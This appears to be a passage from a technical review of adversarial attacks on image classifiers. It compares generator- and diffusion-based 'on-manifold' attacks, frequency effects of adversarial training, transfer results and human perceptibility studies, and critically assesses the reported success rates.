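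The latent budgets in Xiao and colleagues' experiments are also not comparable across datasets. If the codes follow the standard normal distribution that a VAE's training encourages, two random ten-entry MNIST codes are about 4.5 apart in L2 distance. The MNIST budget of 1 per entry allows a move of up to 3.2, or 71% of that distance. For CIFAR-10, two random codes are about 16 apart, and the budget of 0.1 per entry allows a move of up to 1.1, or 7% of the distance. Accuracy under attack was still lower on CIFAR-10, which could reflect the difficulty of the dataset, the blur or the way the decoder stretches distances.

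Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets based on the quality of the generated images. This is reasonable for making plausible images, but it does not put the attacks on a common scale. They also note that the generated images can be far from the originals in pixel space, outside the region that adversarial training covers.

It is safer to compare two networks under the same attack, with the same generator and budget, so the gains of 4 or 5 points mean more than the contrast between 50.18% and 8.51%. Even then, a large budget can hide real differences. Suppose a latent attack can move a code three times as far as the typical distance to an error. If adversarial training doubles that distance, the attack still succeeds nearly every time, and both networks appear to have no robustness. This could be happening here, since all the normal networks in the table have 11% accuracy or less under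 the latent attack.

One way to compare attacks is to plot accuracy over a range of budgets, or to find the smallest change that causes an error, as Fawzi and colleagues did on generated CIFAR-10 images. Another is to fix the success rate and compare how visible the changes are, as Song and colleagues did with their paired images. Poursaeed and colleagues say that the strength of unrestricted attacks is hard to compare fairly because no norm bounds them.

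### Coarse and fine changes inside BigGAN

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, measured the size of change needed and also separated large-scale changes from fine ones. They used a version of BigGAN that builds a 512 × 512 image in stages. Its early layers settle such things as the shape and position of objects, and its late layers add edges and texture. Instead of changing only the code, the attack adds a perturbation $p_i$ to the activations of layer $i$ and lets the remaining layers turn the result into an image:

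$$a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + p_i \odot \sigma_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the layer, $a_i$ is its output and $\sigma_i$ is the typical spread of each neuron's activation, so the attack scales each neuron's change by that spread. The size of the whole change is the L2 norm of all the $p_i$ combined. Restricting the attack to the first, middle or last six of 18 layers gives coarse, medium or fine changes. In one example, an attack that made the classifier label a volcano as a goldfish darkened the sky, added erupting lava and slightly changed the texture of trees and rocks.

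The attack initially limits the perturbation to a length of 1. After each gradient step, it multiplies this limit by 1.03 and adds 0.1, until the classifier outputs a wrong class picked at random beforehand. Five people judged whether the unperturbed image showed its intended class, and those who accepted it then judged the perturbed one. The first check was necessary because people rejected over a quarter of BigGAN's unperturbed images.

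Dunn and colleagues tested two ordinary ImageNet classifiers and two adversarially trained ones. The ordinary classifiers were EfficientNet-B4, with 85.2% accuracy, and a standard ResNet-50, with 76.2%. EfficientNet-B4 had been trained on extra unlabelled images, with strong noise added during training. Both adversarially trained networks were ResNet-50s. One was trained on L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, using the fast gradient sign method, and the other on L2 changes. The paper gives the L2 radius as 0.3, probably a misprint for 3, since training on such small changes is unlikely to have lowered that network's accuracy by 23 points.

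| Classifier | All 18 layers | First six (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, normal training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (L2) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (L-infinity) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

The figures are the mean lengths of the changes that caused the chosen error, so higher figures mean more robust networks. Lengths in different columns are not comparable, because the groups of layers have different numbers of neurons and affect the image differently. Adversarial training made the ResNet-50 14 to 19 times harder to fool in the last column, but about three times easier to fool in the coarse column. Curves that exclude images whose class had changed according to the judges show the same pattern.

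In the earlier experiments on generated CIFAR-10 images, On-Manifold ImageNet and VAEs, adversarial training gave slight protection against latent attacks. Here it made classifiers more vulnerable to one kind of generator-based change. The first column may explain the difference. When the attack could alter every layer, adversarial training increased the required change from 4.2 to about 36. An attack on StyleGAN's layer-by-layer codes, such as the one Lin and colleagues used, can also mix coarse and fine changes, so training against pixel noise may help against the fine changes but hurt against the coarse ones.

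EfficientNet matched the adversarially trained networks when the attack could alter all layers or the middle six, and it kept its advantage against coarse changes. It also differs from them in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. But the comparison shows that a network can gain some robustness to fine changes without losing robustness to coarse ones.

The attack is only loosely "on-manifold", because it adjusts many thousands of activations separately and can push them into combinations that no BigGAN input produces. The judges checked that the class was still recognisable, which determines whether the classifier's answer counts as an error, but they did not vote on whether the image looked like a photograph.

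### Why training against pixel changes could hurt

Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers depend mainly on fine features such as texture. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore those features, because an attacker can alter them easily. The network then depends more on coarse features, some of which are unreliable too, such as a background colour that usually accompanies an object.

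Ignoring one kind of evidence can make a classifier easier to fool through another. For example, let $c$ be the coarse evidence for the correct class and $t$ the texture evidence, both equal to 1 for a clear image. Suppose an ordinary classifier is correct when $c + 2t > 0$. An attacker who can alter only $c$ has to push it from 1 to −2, a change of 3. If the classifier learns to ignore $t$, it is correct only when $c > 0$, and a change of 1 is enough. The Gaussian model predicted a loss of robustness along the manifold for the same reason.

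That account requires fine detail to carry real information about the class, and *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows that it does. The paper separates images into low spatial frequencies, which are broad, smooth patterns of light and dark, and high frequencies, which are fine detail. ImageNet classifiers trained and tested on high frequencies alone reached 50% accuracy, even though people could barely see anything in the images. With only very low frequencies, which reduced the images to blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

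Yin and colleagues then tested, without a generator, how adversarial training affects robustness to perturbations of different frequencies. They added single-frequency waves with an L2 norm of 4 to CIFAR-10 images. The normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. With random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. Tsuzuku and Sato reached a similar conclusion in 2019, according to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023).

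The effect also appears with changes that could occur in real photographs. Yin and colleagues cite results in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. Contrast changes, like the fog on which the RobustBench networks performed poorly, are concentrated in the low frequencies.

In their most direct test of the mechanism, they used no adversarial training and instead placed a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies, forcing it to rely on low ones. Its accuracy fell on fog and contrast changes and rose on noise and blur, the same trade-off that adversarial training produces. The opposite filter, which restricted a network to high frequencies, did not reverse the trade-off. It lowered accuracy on every corruption, most of all on the high-frequency ones.

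Frequency alone cannot be the whole explanation either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, as intended, but less accurate on fog itself, falling from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest fog. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes this drop to the noise destroying the normal statistics of images, and interprets the experiment as a sign that low-frequency corruptions involve no clear trade-off. Yin and colleagues also found that AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations applied during training, improved robustness to almost all corruptions.

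Coarse features in a generator are also different from low frequencies. Moving a dog's outline is a coarse change in BigGAN's early layers, but the moved edge also contains high frequencies. The two sets of experiments therefore measure different things, though both support the general idea that adversarially trained networks rely more on large-scale evidence.

### How far to trust the coarse result

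The size of the effect in BigGAN may depend on the search. An attacker who can alter all 18 layers could leave 12 of them alone, so the smallest successful change can't be longer than when only six layers can be altered. Yet for three of the four classifiers, the mean length was about 36 with all layers and about 22 with the middle six, so the search evidently wasn't finding the smallest changes.

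The allowance grows with every step. If the perturbation always fills it, a length of 33 corresponds to about 72 steps and a length of 89 to about 104. The threefold difference in the coarse column would then be about 30 extra gradient steps. Adversarially trained networks have smoother gradients that point more along the manifold, which could help the search find a coarse change sooner, even if an equally short one exists for the normal network. A search without gradients, or one that shortens each successful change afterwards, could test this, but Dunn and colleagues report neither.

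The human votes were also noisy. For the L-infinity network, the judges rejected 69 unperturbed images in the coarse experiment and 43 in each of the experiments on the middle and last layers, although all three were meant to start from the same images. That difference is unlikely to explain the drop from 89 to 29, and the L2 network shows the same effect without the discrepancy. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the attack skipped images that a classifier already got wrong. The adversarially trained networks got more wrong, so they probably faced a somewhat easier set.

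On MNIST, Dunn and colleagues found that adversarial training did no harm. Changes to the first four layers of a small digit generator fooled a normal network and an adversarially trained one equally easily, while changes to the last four layers fooled the adversarially trained one less easily. They suggest that 28 × 28 digits have too few coarse features for the trade-off to appear. The training was also mild, since an attack at the full L2 training radius of 0.3 lowered accuracy only from 98% to 95%, and the two networks had different architectures. The MNIST result agrees with the dimpled model's prediction that robustness along the manifold stays about the same, and the ImageNet result agrees with the Gaussian model's prediction that it falls.

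## Attacks through diffusion models on robust ImageNet classifiers

People rejected more than a quarter of BigGAN's images before an attack had changed them. Diffusion models make better images, so they could test more cleanly whether adversarially trained classifiers fail on realistic images. Papers from 2025 and 2026 report that diffusion-based attacks fool adversarially trained ImageNet networks between 35% and 76% of the time. But the attackers mostly designed their images to fool normally trained networks, and many of the robust networks they tested were old. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best robust models.

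### Steering the denoising with a classifier

At step $t$ of the denoising, a diffusion model's noisy image $x_t$ is a mixture of a clean image, scaled by $\alpha_t$, and noise, scaled by $\beta_t$. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise. To turn this into an attack, the attacker adds the classifier's gradient to each step, as Collins, French and colleagues (2025) explain in *NatADiff*. Ordinary classifiers handle noisy images badly, so the attacker first estimates the finished image:

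$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \beta_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)}{\alpha_t}$$

In simplified form, the next denoising step then follows the direction

$$-\frac{1}{\beta_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) \;+\; s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log f(\tilde y \mid \hat x_0)$$

where $y$ is the true class, $\tilde y$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, and $s$ is the strength of the attack. The first term pulls towards natural images of class $y$, and the second towards images that the classifier labels $\tilde y$. There is no budget like η, so only the balance between the two terms keeps the image natural. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, denoises an autoencoder's codes, so the gradient also passes through the decoder.

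If the classifier is normally trained, this procedure can produce an ordinary pixel attack. Collins and colleagues show that images made with and without the classifier's gradient can differ by little more than a faint perturbation. To avoid this, they average the classifier's output over several transformed copies of $\hat x_0$, which weakens perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions. They also steer the diffusion model partly towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger" for a burger that the classifier should call a banana.

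An adversarially trained classifier's gradients lie more along the image manifold than a standard classifier's, so steering a diffusion model with them would probably add visible features of the wrong class instead of hidden noise. That would make a white-box attack more meaningful, but also more likely to change the image's true class.

Three other attacks vary the recipe:

- Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, switch the classifier's gradient off once the image fools the classifier, and back on if later denoising undoes the error.
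- Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, also adjust the starting noise, and can blend in the most important regions of a reference photograph.
- Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, retrain the denoising network for 100 iterations on each photograph, so that its output fools the classifier but stays close to the original. They then add a little noise to the photograph and let the altered network remove it.

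The last method changes the generator itself, so the attack also changes the approximate manifold. The altered generator's ability to produce an image is therefore no longer evidence that the image is natural.

### Searching the autoencoder's codes

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. They encode a photograph $x$, adjust its code $z$ for 150 steps and decode the result. The search maximises

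$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[L(f(\tau(G(z))),y)\big] \;-\; \frac{\lambda_\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|G(z)_i-x_i|-\varepsilon,\;0\big)$$

where $G$ is the decoder, $n$ is the number of pixel values, $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the weight of the penalty and τ is a random resize and crop. This is close to OM-PGD, but with a penalty on pixel changes instead of a hard limit on latent ones. Every ten steps the attack also smooths the change to the code, which improves the image but makes the attack less successful.

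A 256 × 256 image has 196,608 pixel values, and its code has 4,096 numbers. The decoded image lies exactly on the decoder's surface, but that surface is a loose approximation of the manifold. In Stable Diffusion, the denoising network supplies codes that correspond to natural images, and this attack does not use it.

The pixel limit is also loose. Shaar and colleagues set ε to 16/255, but the image quality they report for attacks made with a ResNet-50 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20/255. The largest change to a pixel value can't be smaller than that average, so typical images exceed the limit. The success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% when ε varied from 4/255 to 32/255.

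Without any attack, encoding and decoding a typical photograph with this autoencoder changed it by about 13/255 on the same measure. That already exceeds the usual ImageNet pixel budget of 4/255.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

The table lists the results of these five attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Ranges show results across different source networks, the networks whose gradients the attacker used. "Ensemble" means ensemble adversarial training, a 2017 method that trains a network partly on adversarial images made in advance against other, fixed networks.

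| Attack | Target | Target's training (norm and ε) | Access | Success rate | People confirmed the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | ResNet | Early adversarial training (not stated) | Transfer | 55.3–71.3% | No |
| Collins and colleagues | Inception | Early adversarial training (not stated) | Transfer | 58.9–75.7% | No |
| Huang and Tang | Inception-v3 | Early adversarial training (not stated) | Probably transfer | 57.6% | No |
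| Huang and Tang | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ensemble (not stated) | Probably transfer | 48.1% | No |
| Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, from noise | ResNet-50 | Standard (not stated) | Transfer | 34.7% | No |
| Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, from photographs | ResNet-50 | Standard (not stated) | Transfer | 37.9% targeted, 53.3% untargeted | No |
| Xue and colleagues | Two versions of Inception-v3 | Ensemble (not stated) | Transfer | 64.5% and 66.0% | No |
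| Xue and colleagues | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ensemble (not stated) | Transfer | 62.3% | No |
| Shaar and colleagues | Not named | Probably ensemble (not stated) | Transfer | 57.6–74.4% | No |

Huang and Tang do not make clear whether they attacked the robust networks directly. They list these results beside a 93.4% success rate on the normal Inception-v3, which matches their white-box result for that network, so they probably made the images against it and then tried them on the robust networks.

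None of these results is for a named RobustBench leader, and none is clearly white-box.

### How many errors the attacks caused

Some of these errors would have happened without an attack. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that a normal ResNet-50 misclassified 60% of unattacked images that Stable Diffusion made from ImageNet class names. One reason is that some names, such as "drake" and "black widow", are ambiguous. After they removed the problematic names, the error rate was still 28%.

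Their attack from noise fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 34.7% of the time. If that network also misclassifies 28% of the unattacked images, the attack added less than 7 percentage points to its error rate. Its actual error rate on unattacked images may well be higher, because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues conclude that only white-box success rates are reliable for images generated from noise, unless people first remove the corrupted images.

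The same problem affects the highest numbers in the table. Collins and colleagues report that, without an attack, their two robust networks misclassify 3.0% and 5.8% of photographs, but their attack generates images from scratch. They also tested plain classifier guidance with randomly chosen target classes, which fooled the two networks 31% to 40% of the time. This is not far above the 28% that Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measured without any attack.

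Their own attack also blends two classes on purpose. If an image contains both a burger and a banana, the label "banana" is not clearly a mistake. In the untargeted version, the wrong class is the one whose name is closest in meaning to the true class, so people might also struggle to tell the two apart.

Attacks that edit photographs have a better baseline. DiffAttack, an earlier method in the same comparison, edits a photograph through a diffusion model's latent codes. With a ResNet-50 as the source network, it fooled the two robust networks 35.3% and 43.3% of the time, compared with baselines of 3.0% and 5.8%. Most of the increase must come from the edits, though some edits may have made the object unrecognisable.

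The robust network that Shaar and colleagues tested seems to have had a high error rate even without an attack. They compared their attack with seven others, whose average success rates with a ResNet-50 source ranged from 51% to 83% on mostly normal networks. On the robust network, all seven had success rates between 40.9% and 46.5%. Such similar rates suggest that the network misclassifies about 40% of the photographs even when they are unaltered. This is plausible, since one of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s that Dunn and colleagues used got nearly half of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong.

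On that assumption, the latent attack's 57.6% success rate means it changed about 29% of the network's correct answers to wrong ones. This is a real effect, but the attack also changed the images more than most other attacks did. The strongest pixel attack on the normal networks changed the images by about 11/255 on average, compared with 20/255 for the latent attack. Size alone probably does not explain the gap, because DiffAttack's changes averaged about 17/255 and it fooled the robust network only 46.5% of the time.

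The frequency of the changes may also matter. Shaar and colleagues found that their attack mainly changed low frequencies, where Yin and colleagues had found adversarially trained networks to be relatively weak. The attack's highest success rate, 74.4%, came from images made against a VGG-16, but the changes to those images averaged about 29/255.

### What transfer attacks can show

In the tests by Collins and colleagues, PGD images made against a ResNet-50 transferred badly even to a normal ResNet-152, fooling it only 5.2% of the time. They fooled the adversarially trained ResNet 4.9% of the time, so adversarial training can't be what stopped them. These transferred pixel attacks are therefore a poor comparison for the success rates above.

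A fairer comparison uses the same attack on targets trained differently. Collins and colleagues made images with random target classes against a ResNet-50. These images fooled the normal Inception-v3 60.1% of the time and the adversarially trained Inception 58.9%. Xue and colleagues' images fooled the normal Inception-v3 81.3% of the time and its two ensemble-trained versions 64.5% and 66.0%. Adversarial training gave almost no protection in the first case and moderate protection in the second. The first result could also arise if many images were so unclear that any network would misclassify them.

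If people still see the original class, a successful transfer shows that the robust network makes errors the attacker did not look for. An attacker with access to the network's gradients could do at least as well by using the same images, so transfer rates are a lower bound on the network's vulnerability.

They don't show how far above that limit the weakness goes. A low transfer rate is not evidence of safety, because an attack on a normal network will exploit features that the network relies on, such as fine texture, which a robust network may not use. For example, the digits that Song and colleagues generated with a GAN fooled the adversarially trained network they were made for but rarely fooled a second one.

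### Diffusion without a manifold, and a deliberate step off it

Some attacks borrow from diffusion models without searching for natural images. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *AdvAD*, use the equations of diffusion but no generative network. Their attack mixes a photograph with a fixed noise pattern and then removes the noise in steps. Because the pattern is known, this would normally return the original photograph exactly. The attack alters the pattern slightly at each step, using the classifier's gradient, so the final image is

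$$\tilde x = x + \sum_t \lambda_t\,\delta_t$$

where $\delta_t$ is the alteration at step $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is a fixed weight. A cap on each $\delta_t$ keeps the total change within an L-infinity budget. The attack fooled four standard ImageNet networks 99.9% of the time on average, with typical pixel changes of less than one brightness level out of 255. This is a very efficient pixel attack, but it provides no evidence about weaknesses along the manifold.

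Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, do search an autoencoder's latent space, but they leave its surface on purpose. If $z_0$ is the photograph's code, their adversarial image is

$$\tilde x = x + G(z) - G(z_0)$$

The formula keeps the photograph's original detail and adds only the difference between two decoded images. If the autoencoder were perfect, $G(z_0)$ would equal $x$ and the result would be the on-manifold image $G(z)$. Khine and colleagues use this formula because the autoencoder often cannot produce an adversarial image within a small distance of the photograph. Stable Diffusion's reconstruction errors are large enough that this can easily happen.

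They also argue that the method doubles the number of dimensions available to the attacker, from $k$ to $2k$. Their proof gives $2k$ only as an upper limit, and it lets both codes vary. For a given photograph, $z_0$ is fixed, so the attacker searches a shifted copy of the same surface, which still has at most $k$ dimensions. The method's advantage is that the shifted surface passes through the photograph. The attack needs only the classifier's predicted labels, and Khine and colleagues report that it also fools adversarially trained models.

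### Moving towards the manifold inside the pixel budget

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, keep a strict pixel budget and change how PGD searches within it. Each step becomes

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f(P(x+\delta_t)),y)\big)\Big)$$

The only new part is $P$, an "anchoring" operation meant to move an image towards the manifold before it is classified. By default, $P$ shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again, but it can also be a diffusion model that cleans the image or a learned denoiser. The search favours changes that still fool the classifier after $P$ has removed some of the noise. The attack outputs $x+\delta$ without applying $P$, so the final image does not lie on the manifold.

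The full method also learns a good starting perturbation. It takes three preliminary steps that use three slightly altered copies of the source network, so that the attack depends less on that network's peculiarities.

An anchored attack at the network's own training budget is the most direct test of norm-bounded training, because if it succeeds, the network has failed at the task it was trained for. The other attacks in this section can succeed by making changes larger than any the network trained on, or by changing what the image shows. An anchored attack at this budget can't make larger changes, and it can alter the true class only in the rare images where a tiny change is enough to do so.

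The same restriction limits what the attack can find. An ordinary pixel attack could also produce every image it produces, so a perfect pixel attack would succeed on every photograph where the anchored one does. On a network with standard adversarial training, the interesting cases would be photographs where AutoAttack fails but a white-box anchored attack succeeds. These would show that both training and evaluation had missed errors in directions close to the manifold.

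Liu and colleagues ran a weaker test. They made the adversarial images against a normally trained ResNet-50, and their robust targets were three networks with ensemble adversarial training. The perturbation budget was 0.03, or about 7.7/255, nearly twice the usual ImageNet budget. The table gives the success rates, with the two ensemble-trained Inception-v3 networks averaged together.

| Attack | Inception-v3, normal | Inception-v3, ensemble | Inception-ResNet-v2, normal | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble |
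|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16.4% | 9.8% | 13.0% | 5.9% |
| PGD with anchoring by resizing | 22.8% | 14.6% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| Full method, resizing | 35.0% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 10.3% |
| Full method, small diffusion model | 42.2% | 23.8% | 31.5% | 13.7% |
| Stronger base attack | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.0% | 14.8% |
| Full method on the stronger base attack, resizing | 67.2% | 48.2% | 59.2% | 33.9% |

Anchoring alone raised PGD's success on the robust networks by about half, and the full method roughly doubled it. With the stronger base attack, which combines two existing techniques for improving transfer, the full method fooled the robust networks 34% to 51% of the time. So a pixel attack that does poorly in a transfer test can miss many errors within the perturbation budget.

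The normal networks also became easier to fool. In every row, the attack's success rate on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 was between 42% and 57% of its rate on the normal version, so ensemble training gave about the same relative protection with anchoring as without it. If it protected only against changes that lead off the manifold, the gap between the two networks should have shrunk as the attacks moved towards the manifold, but it did not.

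It is uncertain how close the attacks came to the manifold. The two best-performing anchors were diffusion models, which fits the geometric explanation. But with a learned denoiser as the anchor, the full method fooled the robust networks 9.9% of the time on average, slightly less than the 10.1% it reached with no anchor. Simple resizing gave 15.5%. Resizing also resembles an older trick for improving transfer, in which the attacker randomly resizes the image at each step so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel positions. Liu and colleagues support their explanation by measuring how strongly the attacks shift the networks' internal features, but this does not measure distance from the manifold.

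## Human judgements of the attack images

The papers that tested diffusion-based attacks on robust ImageNet networks don't report checking whether people still saw the original class. This would matter less for an ordinary pixel attack, because researchers assume that a change of 4/255 per pixel is too small to turn one object into another. They can't assume this when the limit is on changes to the latent representation, so they need people to judge whether the attacked image still shows the same object.

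### Class, naturalness and signs of alteration

People can judge whether an attack image still shows the original class, whether it looks natural, and whether someone has altered it. These judgements can differ for the same image. For example, a greyscale photograph of a lizard clearly shows a lizard and could have come straight from a camera, but someone looking for edited photographs might well pick it out.

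Only an image's class determines whether the classifier has made an error. Naturalness affects how likely such an image is to occur in practice, and visible alteration matters if the attacker has to get the image past a person. Song and colleagues collected votes on class and separately asked people to spot synthetic digits, while Dunn and colleagues asked only about class. In the tests by Poursaeed and colleagues, the majority vote matched the intended class for 98.7% of the style edits, although workers thought many of those images were generated.

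Preserving the class can be harder when an image has several labels. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked chest X-ray classifiers by adjusting the text input that guides a diffusion model. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the images that attacked a one-disease classifier, but for only 73.8% of those that attacked a 15-disease classifier. The multi-disease attack succeeded only if the classifier missed every disease present, so erasing real signs of illness would help it more. Pal and colleagues note that automatic similarity scores can't detect this.

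People can agree on the class of an unnatural image. Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN to make images that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers would label differently, then asked 60 participants to choose between the two labels. Ten people judged each of the 1,008 images. The majority vote of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% to 51.3% for the four classifiers.

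The classifiers' average of about 50% follows from the design. The two classifiers gave opposite answers to every image, so exactly one of them matched any given participant. But the experiment also showed that none of the four matched participants noticeably more often than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Participants had to pick one of two classes, so they might not have named the same class unprompted.

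### SCOOTER

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 participants only whether an image looked modified. The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The researchers selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each showed a single labelled object, had no obvious edits and were easy for the network to classify. They then ran six attacks with full access to the network.

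Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours selected regions with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) takes new colours from similar objects in real photographs. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack adjusts an image's latent code, AdvPP samples images that are close to the original and misclassified, and ACA searches along what its paper describes as a low-dimensional manifold in the latent space.

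Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked images, one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fazlija and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two of six attention checks hidden among the images.

Fazlija and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the mean ratings of real and attacked images differ by more than 0.2 points, and counted an attack as imperceptible only if they could reject it. They did this because failing to find a difference in an ordinary significance test doesn't prove that there is none. They based the margin on simulations with random groups of 50 participants, in which the mean rating of real photographs varied by up to about 0.2 from chance alone.

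| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap | GPT-4o rating, attacked | Share GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
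| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

None of the attacks was imperceptible. Even the smallest gap, 1.11 points for AdvPP, was more than five times the margin. In a further experiment, Fazlija and colleagues tested an attack that makes its images against other networks and then transfers them to the robust network. The gap was still 1.01 points, and the attack fooled the robust network only 3.6% of the time.

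Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with its imperceptibility, but their figures suggest a trade-off. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between the success rate and the gap in ratings is 0.82, so the more successful attacks tended to be easier to see. The two that people found hardest to spot each fooled the network less than 10% of the time. Seven attacks are too few to show whether there is a trade-off, especially as each ran at only one strength.

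*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced cAdv, reported a very different result. Participants saw an original and an attacked image side by side for three seconds and chose the attacked one as more realistic 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust network may force the attack to make larger changes. The participants in Fazlija's study also had unlimited time and had seen examples of unnatural colouring, so they knew what to look for.

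OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the same images for a few dollars per attack, while a human study cost about £215. It gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating and flagged about 90% of the images from four of the attacks. However, it flagged only 29.5% of AdvPP's images, which people usually noticed. GPT-4o is therefore useful for rejecting crude attacks, but a good score from it doesn't show that an attack would fool people.

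Automatic image-quality scores did worse, ranking NCF best overall although people found it the easiest to spot. This may be partly a statistical artefact, because one of the scores, the Fréchet distance, tends to be higher (worse) for smaller samples, and NCF had about 2,700 successful images while AdvPP had about 240.

### Detectable images and the manifold

If attacked images followed the same distribution as real photographs, nobody could tell the two apart better than chance. The SCOOTER ratings are therefore evidence against the diffusion attacks producing images typical of real photographs. The images could still lie on a generator's surface, since that surface also contains unnatural images.

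The ratings don't show how much of the visible difference comes from the attack. Fazlija and colleagues didn't include photographs passed through the diffusion models without an attack, and Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone changes a typical photograph noticeably. Poursaeed and colleagues did include unedited images from their generator, and the adversarial edits made those images only slightly less realistic.

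An error can still be valid when the alteration is visible. People spotted NCF's images most easily, and the robust ResNet-50 had misclassified every image that participants rated. But three transformer networks without adversarial training classified 85% to 92% of NCF's successful images correctly, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 66% correctly. Most of the images evidently still contained enough information to identify the object, so the robust network's answers were probably real errors.

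ACA's images were less conspicuous, but they are weaker evidence that the networks made errors. The same four networks classified only 27% to 36% of them correctly. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. The low accuracy may mean that the attack transfers well, or that many of the objects are no longer recognisable. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations because nobody asked participants which class they saw.

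### How many class changes would overturn the ImageNet result?

The same uncertainty affects On-Manifold ImageNet, where Lin and colleagues report no human check of the attacked images. This could affect how their results should be interpreted. Their network with standard adversarial training lost 66.08 percentage points of accuracy under OM-PGD-50 and 34.43 points under PGD-50.

Suppose that a fraction $c$ of the latent attack's successes had changed the true class, and that none of the pixel attack's had. If the invalid images no longer count as errors, the latent attack remains more damaging as long as

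$$66.08\,(1-c) > 34.43, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c < 0.479$$

About 48% of the latent attack's successes would have to be invalid to erase the difference. If the rate were 26.2%, the share of multi-disease X-rays that clinicians read differently after the attack, the latent attack would still lower accuracy by 48.8 points. The drop would be 56.2 points if the rate were 15%, which is roughly the share of digits that people did not read as intended in Song and colleagues' attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network. Neither rate comes from StyleGAN images or from classes like those in On-Manifold ImageNet, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

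The calculation favours the network in two ways. It counts every answer to an image whose class changed as correct, although the network could also be wrong about the new class. It also assumes that every pixel attack preserved the class, and if some did not, $c$ would have to be higher than 48% to close the gap. The calculation tests only whether invalid images could explain the difference at these two budgets.

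### When the class changes but the answer does not

The assumption that changes within a pixel budget preserve an image's class can also fail. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) study changes within the budget that alter the true class but not the classifier's answer, and call the results invariance-based adversarial examples. A standard robustness test keeps the original label, so it counts the classifier's unchanged answer as correct.

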